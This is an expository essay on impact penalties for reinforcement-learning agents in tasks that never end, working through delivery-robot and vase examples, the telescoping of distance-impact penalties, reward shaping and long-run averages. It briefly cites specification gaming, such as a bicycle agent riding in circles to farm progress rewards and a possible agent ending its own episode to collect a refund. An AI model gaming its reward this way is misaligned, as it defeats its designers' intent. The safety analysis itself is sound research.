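# Low-impact penalties for agents in infinite-horizon reinforcement learning

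## Impact penalties and tasks that never end

An impact penalty is a term that a designer subtracts from an agent's reward so that the agent finishes its task without changing much else. The idea comes from AI safety research, and its formulas mostly belong to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Many of these penalties depend on the state of the world when the task ends. Many useful agents have tasks that never end, so their designers must define a small impact in some other way.

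### Agents, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the agent receives the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. A state should contain everything about the present that affects what happens next, so that the agent can ignore how it got there. A decision problem with this property is called a Markov decision process. The contents of the state matter for impact penalties because a penalty computed from states can only respond to damage that the states record.

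The agent tries to maximise its return, a sum of all the rewards to come in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ is the reward for the next step, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value, and a reward fifty steps away keeps about 0.5%.

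If a task ends, the designer can set the discount factor γ to 1 and add up the rewards. If it never ends, discounting is hard to avoid. An agent that earned 1 at every step forever and an agent that earned 0.8 would both have infinite undiscounted totals, so comparing the totals would not reveal that the first did better. With γ below 1, a constant reward of r per step adds up to r/(1 − γ), which is finite. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore includes γ < 1 in its definition of a non-terminating decision process. The alternative is to compare agents by their long-run average reward, which is the limit of the average reward per step as the number of steps grows.

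### Tasks with no last step

An episodic task, such as a game of chess, ends and is reset, and the next episode does not depend on the last. A continuing task has no last step. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) gives inventory management, content recommendation and portfolio management as examples in which the designer does not control the environment and so cannot reset it. A program that orders stock for a warehouse, for instance, cannot return to last January's stock levels and try again. Even where a reset is possible, it may be one more event in a longer job. A cleaning robot tangled in cables can ask somebody to carry it back to its dock, and then go on cleaning the same house.

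*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that an episode can be so long that its boundary makes no difference to the agent. Whether the world actually resets therefore matters more than whether a task is labelled episodic. In a simulator, the reset that begins a new episode also repairs whatever the agent broke in the previous one, but damage done in deployment is not undone this way.

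Resets also help with ordinary learning, and Wan and colleagues measured how much. They removed every reset from five simulated robot tasks and ran four standard learning algorithms ten times on each task, for 3 million steps a run. On three of the tasks, no algorithm learned a reasonable policy in most of its runs. When the researchers restored resets at random moments, with a chance of between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 at each step, the learned policies were significantly better on the whole. For the tests without resets, they chose only environments where the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from some transient states. Without that property, they note, no algorithm can guarantee the quality of what it learns, because the agent may enter a bad state that it can't leave. The property fails when damage is irreversible, and an agent that learns on the job in one unbroken run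 may discover that a vase breaks only by breaking it.

### Side effects and the general form of a penalty

A side effect is a change the agent makes to its environment that its task does not require. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, trace the problem to the reward, which has two parts. Designers usually get the part about the task roughly right, since the task is what they were thinking about. The other part covers how the agent should treat everything else, and to specify it, designers would have to foresee whatever could go wrong outside the task. Lindner and colleagues attribute a side effect to the reward only if it would remain under the best possible policy for that reward, so longer training would not remove it.

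The restriction matters because much of the damage machines do is of another kind. In March 2026, two delivery robots broke the glass of bus shelters in Chicago within days of each other, according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*. The reports describe collisions, which presumably served no purpose for the robots and which better driving would prevent. The harder case is a robot that drives perfectly and breaks through the glass because that route is shorter.

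One remedy is to list what the agent must not disturb. Arbital's encyclopedia article *Low impact* explains why such lists are hard to trust. Which features of the world matter depends on human values, so a full list would be long and complicated, and an agent that gains new abilities will sooner or later affect something that nobody thought to include. "Have fewer side effects" may be much simpler to specify or teach. The whole approach depends on its being simpler, and the article concedes that nobody had yet stated the principle compactly.

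Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the approach an early general form by writing the agent's utility as U = u − μR, where u measures success at the task, R measures impact, and μ sets the weight on impact. They wanted u to have an upper bound that the agent could easily approach and R to have none, so that no amount of success could offset an enormous impact. (A discounted return is bounded anyway. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.9, the return cannot exceed 10.) To define R, they imagined that the signal that switches the AI on must pass through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI's impact is the difference between how the world goes if the signal arrives and how it would go if the signal were blocked.

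Taken literally, the difference between the two worlds is always vast, because any act rearranges atoms everywhere in its future. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing the worlds only through a very large number of coarse quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, and only through the probabilities the agent itself could assign to them.

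Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned the idea into something a reinforcement learner can use. They split the measurement of impact into two separate choices. The baseline is the state, or course of events, with which the agent's effects are compared, and the deviation measure d is the function that gives the distance between the current state and that baseline. In the symbols that Lindner and colleagues use, with the penalty weight as λ, the agent's total reward at step t is

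rₜ − λ · d(sₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁)

where sₜ₊₁ is the state in which the agent's action lands it and bₜ₊₁ is the baseline state for the same moment. The penalty weight λ decides how much task reward a unit of deviation outweighs. Krakovna and colleagues explain with two small cases why they prefer a price to a prohibition. An agent that has to cross a room can walk around a vase at the cost of a little time, and a modest penalty is enough to make it do so. An agent that has to make an omelette must break eggs. A strict rule against irreversible changes would stop it from cooking at all, whereas a penalty lets it go ahead if the omelette is worth enough.

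The usual baselines are these:

- Starting state: the state in which the agent began.
- Inaction since the start: the state the environment would be in by now if the agent had never done anything.
- Stepwise inaction: the state that would follow if the agent did nothing from now on, starting from wherever its earlier actions have brought it.

Most authors define "doing nothing" as taking a no-op, an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Each baseline has a flaw. A penalty based on the starting state gives the agent a reason to block changes that other people make. One based on inaction since the start can reward the agent for undoing its own work, and one based on stepwise inaction can miss delayed damage.

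Later work builds on these ideas. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for instance, starts from attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals.

### The delivery robot and the vase

A small example lets us compare the formulas numerically. A robot delivers parcels forever, one per step, by either of two routes. The short route gives a reward of 1 per step, but the first time the robot takes it, it permanently breaks a vase. The long route gives 0.8 per step and avoids the vase. The robot can also take a no-op, which delivers nothing, gives 0 and leaves the vase as it is. The state records only whether the vase is whole, which it is at the start.

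Only the robot can break the vase, so the starting state and inaction since the start give the same baseline, in which the vase is intact. The deviation measure d is 1 if the vase is broken and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9.

Without a penalty, always taking the short route returns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and always taking the long route returns 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. The robot can also switch routes along the way, and the table gives two policies that do this.

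| Policy | Discounted return | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Short route at every step | 10 | broken at the first step |
| Long route for ten steps, then short | about 8.70 | broken at the eleventh step |
| Short route once, then long | 8.2 | broken at the first step |
| Long route at every step | 8 | whole |

The best policy breaks the vase at once. Waiting only loses reward, and going back to the long route afterwards gains nothing, because the vase is already broken. The robot knows its environment perfectly, so the fault lies in the reward, as the definition of Lindner and colleagues requires. Under the task reward, the robot can earn 10 from then on whether the vase is broken or whole. For the robot to spare the vase, a penalty has to reduce the return of the short route by more than 2, counted in discounted reward from the first step.

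A penalty that protects the vase would be easy to set if the task ended. Suppose the robot has ten parcels to deliver, rewards are not discounted, and we subtract λ if the vase is broken after the last delivery. The short route, which breaks the vase, then earns 10 − λ and the long route earns 8, so any λ above 2 makes the long route better. It doesn't matter when the robot breaks the vase, because the penalty depends only on the final state.

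Designers often want this indifference to what happens along the way. A robot that lifts a vase out of its path and then puts it back has done no lasting harm, so there is little reason to penalize the lifting. In *All's Well That Ends Well*, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) proved that the size of their proposed penalty depends only on the agent's final impact on the environment. But the delivery robot never reaches a final step, so it has no final impact. Lindner and colleagues similarly observe that in many tasks no single state marks completion, and the agent receives reward gradually.

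Measuring impact at a fixed date would let the delivery robot take the long route until then and the short route afterwards. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals uses a similar measure, looking for traces of the AI in a slice of the future, perhaps fifty years on. A very distant date doesn't help much either, because small differences can keep growing over time. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) retells a thought experiment in which an AI's actions shift the Earth's balance very slightly and so alter the planets' orbits after a billion years. If impact means the amount of mass out of place, the death of every human being is trivial by comparison. It is also hard to see why the state of the world at some remote moment should be the measure of how carefully a robot delivers parcels today. What should "low impact" mean for an agent whose work leaves no final state to inspect?

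## Why a penalty on final impact disappears when there is no final state

The distance-impact penalty that Griffin and colleagues proposed applies at every step, but its total depends only on the agent's final state. Adding up the per-step penalties shows exactly why the penalty disappears when the agent never reaches a final state.

### The distance-impact penalty

Let dₜ be the distance between the state at step t and the baseline for the same moment. For the action that the agent takes at step t, Naiff and Goel give the penalty as

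pₜ = γdₜ₊₁ − dₜ

so the agent's reward becomes rₜ − λpₜ. The designer computes the distance from chosen features of the state, such as whether the vase is whole. An action that takes the world further from the baseline costs the agent reward, and an action that brings it closer earns some back.

Suppose the delivery robot lifts the vase out of its path and puts it back on the next step, and a vase out of place counts as a distance of 1. The robot receives a penalty of 0.9λ for lifting the vase. It receives a reward of λ for putting it back, which one step of discounting reduces to 0.9λ, so the net penalty is zero. The theorem of Griffin and colleagues guarantees this cancellation in general.

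A single penalty in the last state would have the same effect, but the learner would then have to work out which of perhaps hundreds of earlier actions had caused it. The distance-impact penalty arrives together with the action responsible. Griffin and colleagues note that this suits model-free algorithms, which learn directly from rewards without modelling their environment. They tested the penalty in grid worlds, small simulated environments made of squares, and found that it could prevent side effects while still letting the agent complete its task.

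They also studied what happens when the designer picks the wrong distance. They proved necessary and sufficient conditions for the optimal policies to stay the same, and gave error bounds for optimal policies.

### Adding up the charges

Only the final distance counts because all the distances in between cancel. The return multiplies the penalty at step t by γ^t, so over the first three steps the agent pays (leaving out the weight λ):

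- at the first step, γd₁ − d₀
- at the second step, γ(γd₂ − d₁) = γ²d₂ − γd₁
- at the third step, γ²(γd₃ − d₂) = γ³d₃ − γ²d₂

The terms γd₁ and γ²d₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus. What remains is γ³d₃ − d₀. Every further step cancels the latest distance and puts a new one in its place, so over T steps the total is

p₀ + γp₁ + … + γ^(T−1)p_(T−1) = γ^T d_T − d₀

This is a telescoping sum. The agent can't change d₀, the distance before it acts, which is 0 if the baseline is the starting state. It can only change the first term, its final impact multiplied by γ^T.

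If the distance is bounded, γ^T d_T shrinks towards zero as T grows, because γ is less than 1. The total penalty for an agent that runs forever is therefore −d₀, whatever it does. This adds the same constant to the return of every policy, so the penalty doesn't change how policies rank, however large λ is.

In the vase example, the robot receives an immediate penalty of 0.9λ for breaking the vase. The distance then stays at 1, so the penalty at each later step is 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 before scaling by λ, which gives the robot a reward of 0.1λ per step. These rewards start one step after the break and continue forever, so their discounted sum is 0.1λ × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.1λ × 9 = 0.9λ, which equals the initial penalty.

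Even a very large weight makes no difference. With λ = 1000, the robot's reward for the first trip along the short route is 1 − 900 = −899. Every later trip earns 1 + 100 = 101, and together these trips add 909 in discounted reward. The return is 909 − 899 = 10, the same as without any penalty. The long route still returns 8, so the robot takes the short route and breaks the vase.

The argument assumes that the distance stays bounded, as it does for the vase, where d is never more than 1. An unbounded distance would keep the penalty from vanishing only if it grew very fast. If the robot broke another vase at every step and d counted the broken ones, d_T would equal T, and γ^T × T still goes to zero. With γ = 0.9, the final term for a hundred broken vases after 100 steps is only about 0.0027. The distance would have to grow by about 11% per step for the final term to keep its size.

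### The same formula in reward shaping

This formula appeared more than twenty years earlier in work on reward shaping, which had the opposite aim. Reward shaping gives a learner extra rewards to guide it towards a goal it would otherwise take very long to find. Careless shaping can backfire, as in the standard example that Bahrpeyma (2026) recounts in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal earned rewards for progress, and it learned to ride in circles to collect them repeatedly.

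Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state a number Φ, its potential, and for a move from state s to state s′ adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and his co-workers proved that adding a reward of the form F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the potential of a state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. A transition reward that lacks this form may change them, unless the designer can assume something further about the environment. If the potential of a state is −λ times its distance d from the baseline, F equals −λ(γd(s′) − d(s)), which is what the distance-impact penalty adds to the reward. The penalty therefore leaves the optimal policies unchanged in a discounted task that never ends. This property is useful in reward shaping, and Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024),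 in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, criticize many exploration bonuses because they can inadvertently change which policies are optimal. But the same property makes an impact penalty ineffective, since its only purpose is to change which policies are optimal.

The theorem describes an agent that has finished learning. During learning, shaping affects behaviour, which could make a distance-impact penalty look effective in an experiment. Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 result about learners that keep a table of estimated values. For the usual ways of choosing actions, shaping such a learner's rewards has the same effect as initialising its table with the potentials. In the vase example, the learner would start with an estimate of −λ for a room with a broken vase, and experience would gradually correct it. A learner that stopped early might still avoid the vase, but only because it had not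 yet learned that breaking it gives a higher return.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, looked closely at what such a learner receives from step to step. They split the shaping reward into a part for progress and a part that recurs at every step. For the distance-impact penalty, the same split gives

pₜ = (dₜ₊₁ − dₜ) − (1 − γ)dₜ₊₁

The first bracket is the change in distance. The second term gives the agent a tenth of the current distance (for γ = 0.9) at every step, for as long as the damage lasts. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, the potential measured how near an agent in a grid world was to its goal, so an agent far from the goal received a small bonus at every step, even for turning on the spot or bumping into a wall. Some of the agents that could see only a small area got stuck in loops and never learned the task. Khabibullaev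 and Dandekar suspected that the recurring bonus caused the loops and shifted the potentials to turn it into a penalty. The loops remained, so the bonus alone doesn't explain them. Their results still show that a shaping term can greatly change the course of learning while leaving the optimal policy unchanged. With a potential based on the shortest path around the obstacles, agents learned more quickly how to cross a strip of lava than agents without shaping did.

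### What an ending changes

If a task ends, the final term γ^T d_T remains and the penalty can work. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same sum for shaping rewards and treated the remaining term as an error. In Grześ's example, an agent chooses between two goal states, and entering either one ends the task. The first goal gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Without shaping, the agent should choose the second. With shaping and γ = 0.9, entering the first goal gives 900 and entering the second gives 109, so the agent chooses the wrong one. This happens for any γ above 10/99.

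If the task continued, the agent would lose the 900 it received for entering a state of potential 1000. Each step it stays there gives F = 900 − 1000 = −100, and over an endless stay these losses, discounted to the time of entry, add up to 900. Because the task stops, the agent keeps the 900.

Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state a run stops, even if it stops only because time has run out. For an impact penalty, this means setting the distance to 0 at the last step, whatever has happened to the vase. A robot that broke the vase earlier would then receive a reward of λ on its last step, which would cancel whatever remained of its penalty. The remedy would therefore remove the only part of a distance-impact penalty that protects anything.

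Treating the end as a state that lasts forever has the same result. Theorists often give an episodic task a final state that the agent never leaves and where it earns no reward, so that the same mathematics covers tasks with and without an end. Grześ calls this an absorbing state and notes that in practice people usually stop the run when the agent first enters it. Suppose the robot delivers ten parcels, breaks the vase on the first trip and then sits in an absorbing state. During the ten trips it is penalized 0.9λ and gets back about 0.55λ, which leaves a net penalty of about 0.35λ. If the broken vase still counts in the absorbing state, the robot goes on getting back 0.1λ per step there, and after discounting this exactly cancels the remaining penalty. The deliveries and the damage are the same whether the run stops or continues in the absorbing state, but the penalty affects the total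 only if the end of the episode stops the robot from getting back the rest.

Such a reward for ending the episode can also mislead a learner. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava world, stepping into the lava ended the episode, and the potential there was zero, as Grześ's remedy requires. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava gave a shaping reward of about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal gave about +0.12. Reaching the goal still gave a higher total over the whole episode, but early in training, deaths in the lava more than doubled under a potential based on straight-line distance. A damaged-state refund could plausibly have the same effect on an agent that can end its own episode, for instance by switching itself off.

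A designer may also keep the surviving term on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers giving up the guarantee that the policy stays unchanged in order to learn faster. Distance-impact penalties give up this guarantee for safety, and the practical question is how large λ has to be.

If the robot's task ends after T steps, breaking the vase at once gains it 0.2 per step, which comes to 2(1 − γ^T) in discounted reward. The penalty costs it λγ^T. The vase is safe if λ is greater than 2(1 − γ^T)/γ^T. (Breaking it later costs the same and gains less, so a λ that rules out the first step rules out every other.)

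| Steps in the task | Gain from breaking the vase at once | Share of λ that the robot pays | Smallest λ that saves the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.349 | about 3.7 |
| 50 | 1.99 | 0.00515 | about 386 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.0000266 | about 75,300 |
| 200 | 2.00 | 0.0000000007 | about 2.8 billion |

The robot's gain hardly changes after 50 steps, but discounting keeps shrinking the penalty. In a 200-step task, λ would have to be in the billions, and no finite λ is enough for a task without an end. A higher discount factor only delays the problem. With γ = 0.99, the smallest sufficient λ is about 35 for a task of 100 steps and about 463,000 for one of 1,000 steps.

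A designer who knew T could cancel the discount by multiplying the penalty by 1/γ^T. But if the episode ran longer than planned, the vase would be unprotected, and if it ended early, the penalty would be far larger than intended. In the 100-step task, a λ of 75,300 would still protect the vase if the task stopped after ten steps, but it would also prevent almost any side effect, including those the designer would accept for a good enough reason.

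The factor γ^T also limits the effect of errors in the distance. Suppose the designer's d differs from the right one by at most ε in any state. Then the two versions of the penalty differ by at most λγ^T ε over an episode, apart from a constant, and a policy that is optimal under the wrong distance is at most 2λγ^T ε worse than optimal under the right one. This bound goes to zero as T grows, but only because the penalty itself vanishes, so choosing the right distance brings no benefit either.

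In practice, an agent can be trained for only finitely many steps. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that cutting a run off after H steps leaves a term γ^H φ(s_H) in the objective, where φ is the potential, and that this term depends on the policy. A delivery robot trained in runs of ten steps with λ = 4 would learn to take the long route. If its designer then froze the policy and ran the robot forever, the vase would stay whole. But this protection would come from the length of the training runs, and a robot that kept learning in an unbroken run could lose it.

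The final penalty could also lose its effect during training if the learning algorithm treats the time limit as an interruption. Many algorithms add an estimate of future reward when a run is cut off, since the world has not really ended. For a room with a broken vase, a correct estimate includes future refunds worth λ, which cancel the final term. The same penalty, environment and run length can therefore produce a careful robot or a careless one, depending on how the software handles the time limit.

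### Baselines that move

So far the baseline has been a fixed state with an unbroken vase. The baseline could instead be the state the environment would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start, which moves whenever the environment changes by itself. One might hope that a moving baseline would stop the distances from cancelling.

The penalty terms still cancel when the baseline changes. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that potentials may change over time without changing the optimal policy, provided the formula uses each state's potential at the time the agent visited it. In the telescoping sum, d₁ at the end of the first step is therefore the same number as d₁ at the start of the second, even if the baseline has changed in between. Devlin and Kudenko illustrated the theorem with agents whose potentials changed at random and never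 settled.

Suppose the vase's owner would have thrown it away at step 21. The baseline then contains a whole vase up to step 20 and no vase afterwards, and a missing vase counts the same as a broken one. A robot that breaks the vase on its first trip is penalized 0.9λ, then receives 0.1λ per step for 19 steps. When the baseline changes, the distance drops from 1 to 0, and the robot receives λ. The timing of these rewards is different, but their discounted total is again 0.9λ, which cancels the penalty.

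Bahrpeyma states two conditions for a continuing task. The potentials must stay within fixed bounds over all states and times, and each step must begin with the potential at which the previous one ended. A designer could deliberately break the second condition. For example, stepwise inaction restarts the baseline from the agent's current state. If each step's penalty also starts from a distance of 0, the penalty is just γdₜ₊₁ and the sum no longer telescopes. This is a different penalty, and its total depends on the whole trajectory.

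### Leaving out the discount

Setting γ to 1 would remove the factor γ^T that destroys the penalty. The sum would then telescope to d_T − d₀, and final impact would count in full however late it came. Grześ allows γ = 1 if the process runs for a limited number of steps, or if every state has a path to a final goal state that gives no reward and all other states give negative rewards. The delivery robot meets neither condition if it works forever.

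Removing the discount does help for tasks of limited length. The short route gains 0.2 per step, so over T steps λ only has to exceed 0.2T to save the vase, which is 20 for a hundred deliveries and 200 for a thousand. But if the task never ends, the robot incurs λ once and gains 0.2 at every step, so the gains offset any finite λ after 5λ deliveries. Comparing policies by their long-run average reward does not save the vase either. A single penalty of λ spread over T steps is λ/T per step, which goes to zero as T grows, so the short route averages 1 per step and the other route averages 0.8.

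A designer could instead discount the task reward and leave the penalty undiscounted. In the vase example, the short route then returns 10 − λ and the long route returns 8, so any λ above 2 is enough to protect the vase, even though the task never ends. Breaking the vase later is even worse for the robot, because the penalty is still λ but the gain is smaller. This approach has problems when the robot can repair the damage.

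If a robot tracks mud across a hall at every odd step and mops it up at every even step, the distance alternates between 1 and 0. The running total of the penalty alternates between λ and 0 and never settles, so the robot has no final distance, even in the limit. The designer would have to choose a number to use in its place. If it is the highest value that keeps recurring, a robot that muddies the hall once every million steps would receive the same penalty as one that never mops. If it is the lowest, a robot that mops once every million steps would receive no penalty. Averaging the running total over time gives λ/2 here, which seems fairer, but the penalty then measures the robot's long-run behavior and has little to do with any final state.

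Even when the distance settles, the robot may have no reason to tidy up at any particular moment. Suppose there is mud on the floor, the robot earns 1 per step by delivering parcels, and mopping takes one step and earns nothing. The designer charges λ only if the mud stays forever, so the robot can avoid the charge by mopping at any time. With a discount factor of 0.9, mopping at once gives a return of 9, putting it off for ten steps gives about 9.65, and putting it off for fifty gives about 9.995. Never mopping gives 10 − λ.

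There is no best time to mop, because waiting one more step always reduces the discounted loss from the missed delivery. A robot that chooses at each step between mopping now and mopping at the next step will therefore never mop. It ends up with 10 − λ, which is worse than if it had mopped immediately when λ is greater than 1. In a ten-step task, the same reasoning would lead the robot to mop on the tenth step, because there would be no eleventh.

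Restricting the robot to policies that depend only on the present state helps only if those policies are also deterministic. A deterministic robot sees the same muddy floor at every step, so it must either mop now or never mop, and with λ above 1 it mops now. A robot that can act at random does better by delaying. Mopping with probability 1 in 100 at each step gives an expected return of about 9.91 and leaves the mud on the floor for 99 steps on average, while a probability of 1 in 1,000 gives about 9.99. The return keeps rising as the probability shrinks, but at zero the robot never mops and incurs the penalty λ. An accumulated penalty, which applies again at every step that the mud stays on the floor, would give the robot a reason to mop now.

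## Charging for impact at every step

An accumulated penalty charges the agent for the distance itself, at every step, for as long as the world stays away from the baseline. If the action at step t leads to a state at distance dₜ₊₁, the agent's reward for that action becomes rₜ − λdₜ₊₁, which is the form that Krakovna and colleagues use. Over an endless task the agent pays

λ(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …)

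No term in this sum is negative, so the terms can't cancel each other. An accumulated penalty therefore still affects which policy is best when a task has no end, whereas the penalty of Griffin and colleagues telescopes away.

### What lasting damage costs

An effect of size d that begins now and never ends incurs a total penalty of λd(1 + γ + γ² + …), which is λd/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this is ten times the penalty for a single step. An effect that ends after k steps incurs a penalty of λd(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). If a vase out of place counts as an effect of size 1, the penalty is λ for one step out of place and about 6.5λ for ten. Putting the vase back prevents further penalties but does not cancel earlier ones.

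In the vase example, a robot that always takes the short route earns 1 − λ per step, because the vase is broken after every trip, and its return is (1 − λ)/(1 − γ). The long route returns 0.8/(1 − γ), so it is better whenever λ exceeds 0.2, for any discount factor. Breaking the vase later doesn't help, because from that step on the robot faces the same choice between 1 − λ and 0.8. A weight of 0.25 is enough for a task that never ends, whereas the distance-impact penalty needed a weight in the billions for a task of 200 steps.

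If the vase breaks by accident, the robot incurs a penalty of λ at every later step on either route. The penalty then no longer affects its choice, so it switches to the short route.

The two penalties differ by a single factor. Suppose we drop γ from the distance-impact formula, so that the agent pays λ(dₜ₊₁ − dₜ) at each step. If the distance starts at 0, the discounted total is

λ(1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …)

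which is an accumulated penalty with the weight λ(1 − γ). The robot now pays λ for breaking the vase and never receives the 0.1λ per step that used to cancel the charge. With γ = 0.9, λ has to exceed 2 in this version, which is the same condition as 0.2 per step.

### One-off gains

The threshold of 0.2 doesn't depend on γ because the robot's gain from the short route recurs at every step, just as the charge does. But many gains come only once. Suppose breaking the vase lets the robot deliver one urgent parcel, for a one-time gain of g. The discounted charges still add up to λ/(1 − γ), so the robot leaves the vase intact if λ is greater than g(1 − γ). This threshold falls towards zero as γ approaches 1.

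| Discount factor γ | Smallest λ that blocks a gain of 0.2 per step | Smallest λ that blocks a one-off gain of 1 | Largest one-off gain that λ = 0.25 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 25 |
| 0.999 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 250 |
| 0.9999 | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 2,500 |

A designer who wants a far-sighted agent and sets λ at 0.25 to save the vase also rules out nearly every other lasting change, harmless or not. Cooking an omelette, which Krakovna and colleagues want their agent to be able to do, brings a one-off gain but leaves the eggs broken forever. The robot's own deliveries could be a problem too. If the deviation measure counts a delivered parcel as a distance of 1, each delivery earns a single reward of 1 but incurs a total discounted penalty of 2.5 at γ = 0.9, so the robot does better by taking no-ops.

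The designer can leave the parcels out of d. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025), which trains agents to change chosen variables and leave the rest alone, takes this approach by setting the penalty weight on the chosen variables to zero. The agent is then not penalized for changes that the task requires, but it is still penalized for harmless changes that accompany them, such as a track that the robot's wheels wear into a gravel path.

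Whether the large penalty is a fault depends on what d measures. If the robot contaminates a well, people suffer from it every day, so a penalty that recurs every day is about right. A worn track in the gravel may bother nobody after the first week. The accumulated penalty grows the same way in both cases, as if a change did harm for as long as it existed.

The stepwise inaction baseline has the opposite problem. Krakovna and colleagues note that it penalizes each transition only once, since at the next step the broken vase is already part of the baseline. The total penalty for the damage is therefore λ, which outweighs a one-off gain of g if λ is above g, whatever the discount factor. But to outweigh the short route's recurring gain, λ has to exceed 0.2/(1 − γ), which is 2 for γ = 0.9 and 200 for γ = 0.999.

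Task length also matters. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, an episode lasted 20 steps, and for each penalty and environment they tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the best. Lasting damage of size 1 adds a total penalty of at most 20λ over 20 undiscounted steps, but 100λ in an endless task with γ = 0.99. A weight tuned on short episodes could therefore be far too strict for an agent that keeps running.

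### When cleaning up pays

The previous section ended with a robot that kept putting off mopping a muddy floor. Mopping takes one step, during which the robot misses a delivery worth 1. Under an accumulated penalty, leaving the mud for one more step adds a penalty of λ, while postponing the missed delivery by one step increases the robot's discounted reward by 1 − γ. The robot should therefore mop now if λ is greater than 1 − γ and never mop if it is smaller, so there is no range of λ in which mopping later is best.

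With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.25, mopping at once returns 9, mopping after ten steps returns about 8.02 and never mopping returns 7.5, so a finite penalty for each step of delay is enough to make the robot mop at once.

Longer jobs are harder to justify. If mopping takes n steps and the floor only counts as clean after the last of them, the robot should do it when

λ > (1 − γⁿ)/γⁿ⁻¹

For γ = 0.9, a 10-step job needs a weight of about 1.7 and a 50-step job about 174. With λ = 0.25, the robot will do jobs of up to 2 steps at γ = 0.9, 22 steps at γ = 0.99 and 223 steps at γ = 0.999. It leaves any mess that would take longer to clean, even though the mess then lasts forever. This happens because the lost deliveries come first and are discounted less, while most of the benefit of a clean floor comes too late to count for much.

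Repairs that make things worse before making them better raise the same difficulty. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with six positions in a row, numbered 0 to 5. A robot starts at 0 and its goal is 5, where it can stop at no further cost. A move from position x costs x + 1, so the five moves to the goal cost 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The robot can also push against the wall at position 0 forever, at a cost of 1 per step. Without discounting, the total cost of pushing forever is infinite. But with a discount factor of 0.9, pushing forever costs 10 and going to the goal costs about 11.4, so the optimal policy never leaves position 0. The robot heads for the goal only if the discount factor is above about 0.916.

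Georgiev and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one policy reaches the goal and another runs in a loop, there are costs and a discount factor for which the best policy under discounting loops forever instead of reaching the goal.

We can read the costs in their example as impact. A leaking pipe does 1 unit of damage per step. To mend it, a robot has to open the wall and then the floor, and the damage rises to 5 units per step before it stops. An agent with an accumulated penalty and γ = 0.9 leaves the pipe leaking.

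A higher discount factor would lead the agent to mend the pipe, but Georgiev and colleagues regard tuning it as a heuristic and would rather designers optimize physically meaningful quantities, such as time or energy. A higher factor also increases the penalty for every harmless lasting change. They mention the average cost per step as another way to keep the total finite, and this average can also measure impact.

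### The long-run average

The long-run average of the distance is

D = lim (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T)/T as T → ∞

Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, trace the use of this average for rewards to Howard's work in 1960. They note that it is finite for every policy that chooses actions based only on the current state, if there are finitely many states. A policy that changes with time may have no average. For example, if the robot keeps the hall clean for one step, muddy for two, clean for four, muddy for eight and so on, the running average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

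For the hall that is muddy at every other step, the average is 1/2. The average is 0.000001 for a robot that muddies the hall for one step in a million, and 1 for a robot that never mops.

If we charge λD against the average reward, the short route earns 1 − λ and the long route earns 0.8, so the agent again spares the vase when λ > 0.2. The threshold is the same because the discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ approaches the average reward as γ approaches 1 (*A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method*, 2021). For a very patient agent, with γ close to 1, the accumulated penalty therefore acts as a charge on the long-run average.

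A one-off gain adds nothing to the average, however large. If a hole in a wall counts as a deviation, then for any λ above zero a robot would refuse to drill one, even to earn a single reward of a million points. This is the limiting case of the threshold g(1 − γ), which shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

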